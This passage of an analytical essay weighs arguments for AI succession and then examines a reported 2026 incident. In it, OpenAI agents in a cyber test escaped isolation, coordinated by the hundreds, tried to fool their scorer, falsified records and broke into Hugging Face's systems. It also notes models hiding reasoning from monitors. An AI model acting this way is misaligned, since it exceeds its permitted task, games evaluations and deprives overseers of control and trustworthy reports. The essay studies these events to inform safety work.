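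Sutton's condition that succession be voluntary also fits badly with his forecast that it is inevitable. A patient consents to surgery only if the surgeon would have accepted a refusal. If succession will happen whatever people say, it is voluntary only in the sense that some of them don't mind. If people can refuse, somebody would have to enforce their refusal against the laboratories that want to continue, which would take something like the central control Sutton opposes.

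The most promising version of succession would happen slowly, through personal choices. One reader of *Alignment and succession*, an essay against replacing humanity, imagines people several decades from now who know an AI so compassionate and wise that they choose it as their descendant instead of having a child. Nobody would force them, and over a few centuries the human population might shrink to almost nothing without anyone breaking a promise.

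But a series of free choices can produce a result that nobody chose. In Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, every company adopts AI voluntarily, and the same reader points out that some versions of it violate nobody's property rights. People who declined would still need land, energy and legal protection in a world that no longer depended on them. Kulveit and colleagues compare people in this position to the Indigenous peoples of North America, whose cultures in some ways flourish today but who have little power over the states around them. A voluntary succession would have to guarantee more than that to people who refuse, and enforce the guarantee on machines much stronger than they are.

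### What would make a successor worth having

Some people who expect succession have tried to say what would justify it. Daniel Faggella, who hosts the podcast The Trajectory, uses the term "worthy successor" for an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly let it decide the future of life. Sutton was the second guest in Faggella's series on the subject, and Faggella titled the episode *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place*.

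The cosmologist Martin Rees thinks whether we should welcome succession to AI depends on whether the AI is conscious. According to The Trajectory's *If They’re Conscious, We Should Step Aside* (2025), he sees humanity as a stepping stone between Darwinian life and minds that design their own successors. He thinks losing our species would be less tragic than wasting the chance of a far more varied future.

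The "if" in that title is important because nobody has a reliable test for consciousness in a machine, and asking the machine would not settle the question. Kulveit notes that some personas of the chatbot GPT-4o have already persuaded people to give them resources and campaign for AI rights, but this shows only that they are persuasive. If people stepped aside for machines that felt nothing, there might be nobody left to enjoy the varied future, and no way to undo the mistake. The opposite mistake is also possible. A reader of *Alignment and succession* asks what would follow if keeping humans in control caused enormous suffering among AIs. That would be a strong reason to treat AIs well or build fewer of them, but it would not by itself give them a right to rule. Nobody concludes that babies or animals should govern because they can suffer.

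Welfare is another possible test. Faggella's interview with the philosopher Peter Singer is titled *Optimizing the Future for Joy, and the Exploration of the Good*. Singer is a utilitarian, best known for arguing that an animal's suffering matters as much as a similar human's, and the same reasoning extends to any machine that can suffer. A defender of succession could add that if digital minds could be much happier than people and needed fewer resources, a universe full of them would contain more joy. But this argument would equally justify replacing the population of an unhappy country with happier immigrants, whatever the inhabitants wanted. Joy is also not guaranteed. Hendrycks warns that unchecked competition could leave AIs locked in permanent conflict, which would be as bad for them as for us.

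A third test is continuity with human values, which Faggella put into the title of his interview with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, *AGI That Evolves Our Values Without Replacing Them*. *Alignment and succession* explains the appeal by imagining a visitor who loves a forest and is offered a replacement made of plastic plants, with more of whatever the visitor can name, such as greenness or birdsong. The visitor is right to refuse, because no list captures what they love. The essay argues that an AI might likewise maximize happiness and meaning while losing everything its definitions of them left out.

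A reader replied that plastic is too easy to object to. Loggers cut down more than 99% of the original forest in the eastern United States, and a fungus then all but wiped out the American chestnut. Advanced technology might bring back the giant trees, remove the ticks and add walkways high above the ground. The reader's best point is that most people would probably love that forest, but they would be judging it by ordinary human standards. The example supports improvements that people can judge for themselves, but not handing that judgement to something else.

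Another reader rejected the idea of continuity and felt no more attached to the humans of 10,000 years from now than to a civilization of AIs, since both would be strangers. This argument is hard to answer for the distant future but easier for the next 20 years, because a fast succession would happen to people alive now, including the reader, who admitted to wanting to go on existing.

Most of Kulveit's essay, *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, is about why such views spread. Kulveit argues that people who build AI know the arguments that it might be catastrophic but also want to be the heroes of their own lives, and that believing it is noble to replace humanity relieves this tension. In the comments, one reader objected that people also reach these views by reasoning, and that a similar story would explain away fear of AI, which flatters those who hold it with a sense of secret knowledge.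 Kulveit answered that the philosophy of value is so difficult that clever people can find profound-sounding reasons for almost anything, and that almost no philosophers endorse the kinds of successionism he describes. The objection is still a good one, because a belief's origin can be a reason to check it carefully, but checking it means examining the arguments.

Kulveit makes a stronger criticism in his appendix, which is that defenders of succession often move between a modest claim and a bold one. The modest claim is that some form of succession may happen one day and may even be desirable. Kulveit can accept this, and he allows that a much wiser humanity might decide to hand over after long reflection. The bold claim is that the succession we will get if nobody intervenes is a good one. Rees, Singer and Aaronson support only the modest claim, since they discuss what a successor ought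 to be like. The fourth premise is about what will win, and in Hendrycks's account, selection favors consciousness, joy or human values only if they help an agent spread. Sutton's confidence that power flows to the most capable machines by itself therefore weakens his reason to expect a worthy successor.

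## Whether the conduct of today's language-model agents is evidence of danger

Companies already use language models as agents that carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision, whereas Russell's coffee robot is imaginary and the selfish agents that Hendrycks expects evolution to favor are still a forecast. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. LeCun is calm about such agents because he thinks they are too weak to threaten humanity and blames their misbehavior on the people who built their test environments.

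### How weak the models still are

박 reports that LeCun said in Seoul on October 12, 2026, that current AI was not clever enough to control humanity and that, outside mathematics and software, it mainly reproduced what people already know. In January he had said that language models would never reach humanlike intelligence, according to Fortune (2026).

He was right to make an exception for mathematics. On October 18, six days after he spoke, OpenAI's models found a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI announced the proof in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that in November an Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with an unreleased version of Claude. Mathematicians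 had tried to prove the hypothesis for more than 150 years.

The exception for software is more awkward for LeCun. An AI that escaped human control would first need computers to run on, money, and a way to keep people from switching it off. It could pursue all three by writing software and hacking into other people's systems. If language models can already do original work of that kind, their lack of originality elsewhere is less reassuring.

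They are also improving at other paid work. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) created the *Remote Labor Index*, which tests agents on real freelance projects by measuring how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its newest public model in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). That is more than sixteen times the earlier score, though the model still fails on most projects.

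The evidence supports LeCun better when a task involves seeing or moving. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues (2026) collected 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models got at least 96% right on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right every time over repeated tries and slight variations of each question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped far less with images than with text. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had language models control a simulated robot in ten tasks. The best model succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts.

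These failures fit what LeCun says language models lack. They would matter a great deal if the danger came from robots, but they matter much less for an agent that works by typing commands.

### Whether the gains count as scaling

The results of 2026 might refute the scaling skeptics only if scaling, rather than new methods, produced them. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, was the first author of the 2020 paper that described scaling with mathematical laws. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he writes that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to the growth in capabilities in recent years. Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, and outsiders had usually overestimated the number.

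*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would achieve as much as one 36 times larger did two years earlier.

By November 2025, companies were reportedly using more computing power for reinforcement learning than for training models to predict text. Sutskever told Patel that month, "I wouldn't even call it scaling." He thought it was better to ask whether this was the most productive use of the computers.

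Events in 2026 did not disprove the skeptics' shared claim, but it implies less about the future than it seemed to. If new training methods don't count as scaling, companies can make language models far more capable without disproving it. LeCun's claim that language models will never reach humanlike intelligence is bolder, because it covers improved language models as well as bigger ones.

It hardly matters for control whether a model learned to break into computers through more chips or better training. It does matter to anyone who wants to slow AI down by limiting computing power, since better algorithms partly get around the limit. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so a limit would also slow the search for those algorithms.

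### What OpenAI's agents did in July

The company Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets. After the break-in, OpenAI let three outside researchers study the agents' messages and written reasoning at its offices for six days. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities and behavior, and one came from Redwood Research. They published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

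OpenAI had been testing how well its models could attack software, and had turned off some safeguards to see their full abilities. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use only that flaw to obtain a secret code. METR quotes an estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken this way, so many agents had an impossible task and weren't told.

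The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the secret code for any task, which they could have submitted for a perfect score. But they had read a paper about the test and wrongly believed that OpenAI was using an automated scorer to check how they had obtained the code, so they spent the following days looking for ways to fool it.

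The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort and involved about 700 agents. METR used an AI model to classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest period. It found that 97 joined to learn about the scorer or gain access to it, 89 to look for solutions or records of other agents' attempts, 66 out of a broader interest in shared infrastructure or login credentials, and 21 to help the other agents. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications carefully.

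The agents divided up the work. One handed out hundreds of assignments, and others recruited volunteers for experiments that would probably ruin the volunteer's score. Some agents urged another, which still had plenty of its budget, to end its run for the group's benefit. It hesitated, then reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

Many agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and METR found none that concluded it was allowed. One of them reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." But one agent refused to take part because it recognized the activity as malicious, and another vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because it considered this manipulative. A few thought about alerting a human, but none tried to.

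### Leaky sandboxes and unintended aims

In *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*, Constantin (2026) quotes LeCun as saying of incidents involving language-model agents, "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do." LeCun called the sandboxes "leaky and horribly designed" and the incidents "totally preventable," and said that many AI laboratories lack a basic grasp of cybersecurity.

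OpenAI's technical report largely supports his account of the engineering. Agents had been leaving each other notes on a shared service since May. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test but advised that there was no need to stop it. On July 5, they discovered that agents had taken administrator control of the service. OpenAI made repairs and resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7, and by July 11 agents were inside Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI connected the break-in to its agents on July 20, a week after Hugging Face had locked them out. The company concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

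LeCun is less convincing when he says the agents did what they were asked. Their instructions allowed only one way of solving the task and said that any other would fail. OpenAI calls the agents' actions "unintended," though it also describes them as a byproduct of trying to solve the test.

Perhaps LeCun means that the agents were still trying to pass the test. A reader of a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence similarly suggests that a system trying very hard to complete a task may benefit from communicating, hiding information or influencing its evaluator. This explanation is plausible, but it also describes instrumental convergence. In Russell's example, a robot disables a human because it was asked to fetch coffee. If OpenAI's agents attacked a company because they had been asked to pass a test, their conduct is evidence for Russell's side of the 2019 argument.

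LeCun said in that argument that nobody would be stupid enough to build such a machine without brakes. Seven years later, he accused leading AI companies of building terrible brakes. He can reply that engineers learn from accidents, as they did with jets, and that a future machine could check its guardrails before acting. OpenAI has promised stronger isolation, more monitoring of agents' reasoning and changes to training. But if companies do not reliably include good brakes now, it is a mistake to assume they will when the machines are more powerful.

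Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, took a much more pessimistic view of the incident, writing in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence. She called it "a major warning shot" and said it might be the last one people get. On this reading, the agents had acquired aims that nobody intended, and the leaky sandbox merely let them act on those aims. The agents' self-sacrifice is some of the best evidence for this, because an agent that cared only about its own score would not give up that score to help strangers.

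However, many of the volunteers believed they had already lost their chance of a good score. A researcher also noted that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases, and they may have mistaken other agents' requests for instructions. OpenAI adds that it trained the research model while agents were using an unauthorized message board, so the model may have learned in training that such boards were useful. That would explain the behavior without assuming that the agents were loyal to one another, but it would also mean that OpenAI had accidentally taught its model something harmful, which is what people who worry about alignment expect.

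### Evidence that could separate the two readings

Weak sandbox security explains how the agents got out but not why they tried, so both readings could be partly right. Researchers could repeat the test with a few changes to find out how far the agents' goals went beyond a passing score.

| Change to the test | Expected if agents only want to pass | Expected if agents have wider aims |
|---|---|---|
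| Every task has a permitted solution | Most solve it and stop | Some still seek access they do not need |
| Agents know that nobody checks their method | They submit the code and stop | Some continue to collect credentials |
| An agent can help others only by lowering its own good score | It refuses | It often helps |

If the agents behaved harmlessly in all three tests, that would suggest that the impossible tasks were the main cause of the harmful behavior. But real work also includes impossible tasks, and no company can promise its customers never to assign one.

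METR could not run experiments on the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it and cut off access, even for OpenAI's own researchers. GPT-5.6 Sol is still available, but it accounted for only about 5% of the agents, so good behavior from it would not show that the main model is safe.

Researchers could also count attempts to escape rather than successful escapes. Better sandboxes should reduce escapes whatever the agents want. If attempts remained common in well-built sandboxes, poor cybersecurity could not be the whole explanation. METR has already documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. METR wants companies to log them systematically and to investigate the motives behind the worst ones and how training produced those motives. The terms of the Hugging Face investigation excluded that last question, as well as whether the agents would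 have done something worse in other circumstances.

Attempts to deceive humans would be stronger evidence of danger than attempts to fool a scorer. METR found few attempts to deceive humans, and the clearest cases involved misleading descriptions of malicious files. At least 7% of the agents' records contained falsified entries, but all those METR found were small tests of a technique, and the agents said they were trying to trick the scorer.

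This finding is tentative because the investigators had too much material to read themselves and gave most of it to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. They noticed that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. Most of the evidence about motives also comes from the agents' written reasoning. Mills reports that, according to people familiar with the companies' work, the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a "cover story" to satisfy human monitors. If this becomes common, investigators of the next incident will have less reliable evidence about why the agents acted as they did.

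### Low risk because of limited ability

In October 2026, METR published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that this was correct, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

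METR therefore partly agrees with LeCun's statement in Seoul that current AI is not clever enough to take over. But it treats limited ability as a temporary reason for low risk. It found Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. It came to think, based on unpublished examples, that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

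The risk from a language model could be low today for reasons that will not last. METR's judgement covers Anthropic's models up to July, and Mills says both Anthropic and OpenAI now have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones.

LeCun expects powerful future AI to be objective-driven, with guardrails that language models lack. Even if he is right, those guardrails would not restrain the language models that companies are making more powerful in the meantime.

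### Sutskever's prediction that companies would become paranoid

Sutskever told Patel in November 2025 that AI did not yet feel powerful to the people working on it, because it made so many mistakes. He predicted, while allowing that he might be wrong, that once AI did feel powerful, all AI companies would change their approach to safety and become "much more paranoid."

A year later, Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest models, and that recent breakthroughs had shocked researchers. Some employees thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models. People became more afraid after seeing what the systems could do, which is close to what Sutskever described.

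But his prediction was about companies, and the companies have changed less than their employees' opinions have. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it had delayed part of the training of a recent model to improve security, and that it might hold back even to its own disadvantage. Both chief executives spoke publicly in favor of slowing or limiting AI development before Mills's article appeared, and again days later. The companies have done more than talk, but a delay of some weeks is a small sacrifice if the danger is as great as some employees believe. Several employees told Mills that executives no longer grasped how serious the risks were, and some feared that executives would put profit before safety.

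One proposal is to keep the strongest models inside the companies. This would keep them away from criminals and careless customers, but the research model behind most of the July attack was internal. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills.

Sutskever also said that all AI companies would change, but the evidence here comes from only two, Anthropic and OpenAI. AMI Labs is a clear counterexample, judging by the views of its founder, LeCun. So far, Anthropic and OpenAI have changed in the direction Sutskever predicted, but he has not yet been shown to be right about how large the change will be or how far it will spread.

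LeCun also calls some people in AI laboratories paranoid, but he means it as a criticism. Employees' fear does not prove that a technology is dangerous, and outsiders cannot question Mills's anonymous sources. But some of those sources have direct knowledge of the unreleased models, and LeCun has offered no evidence about how those models behave.
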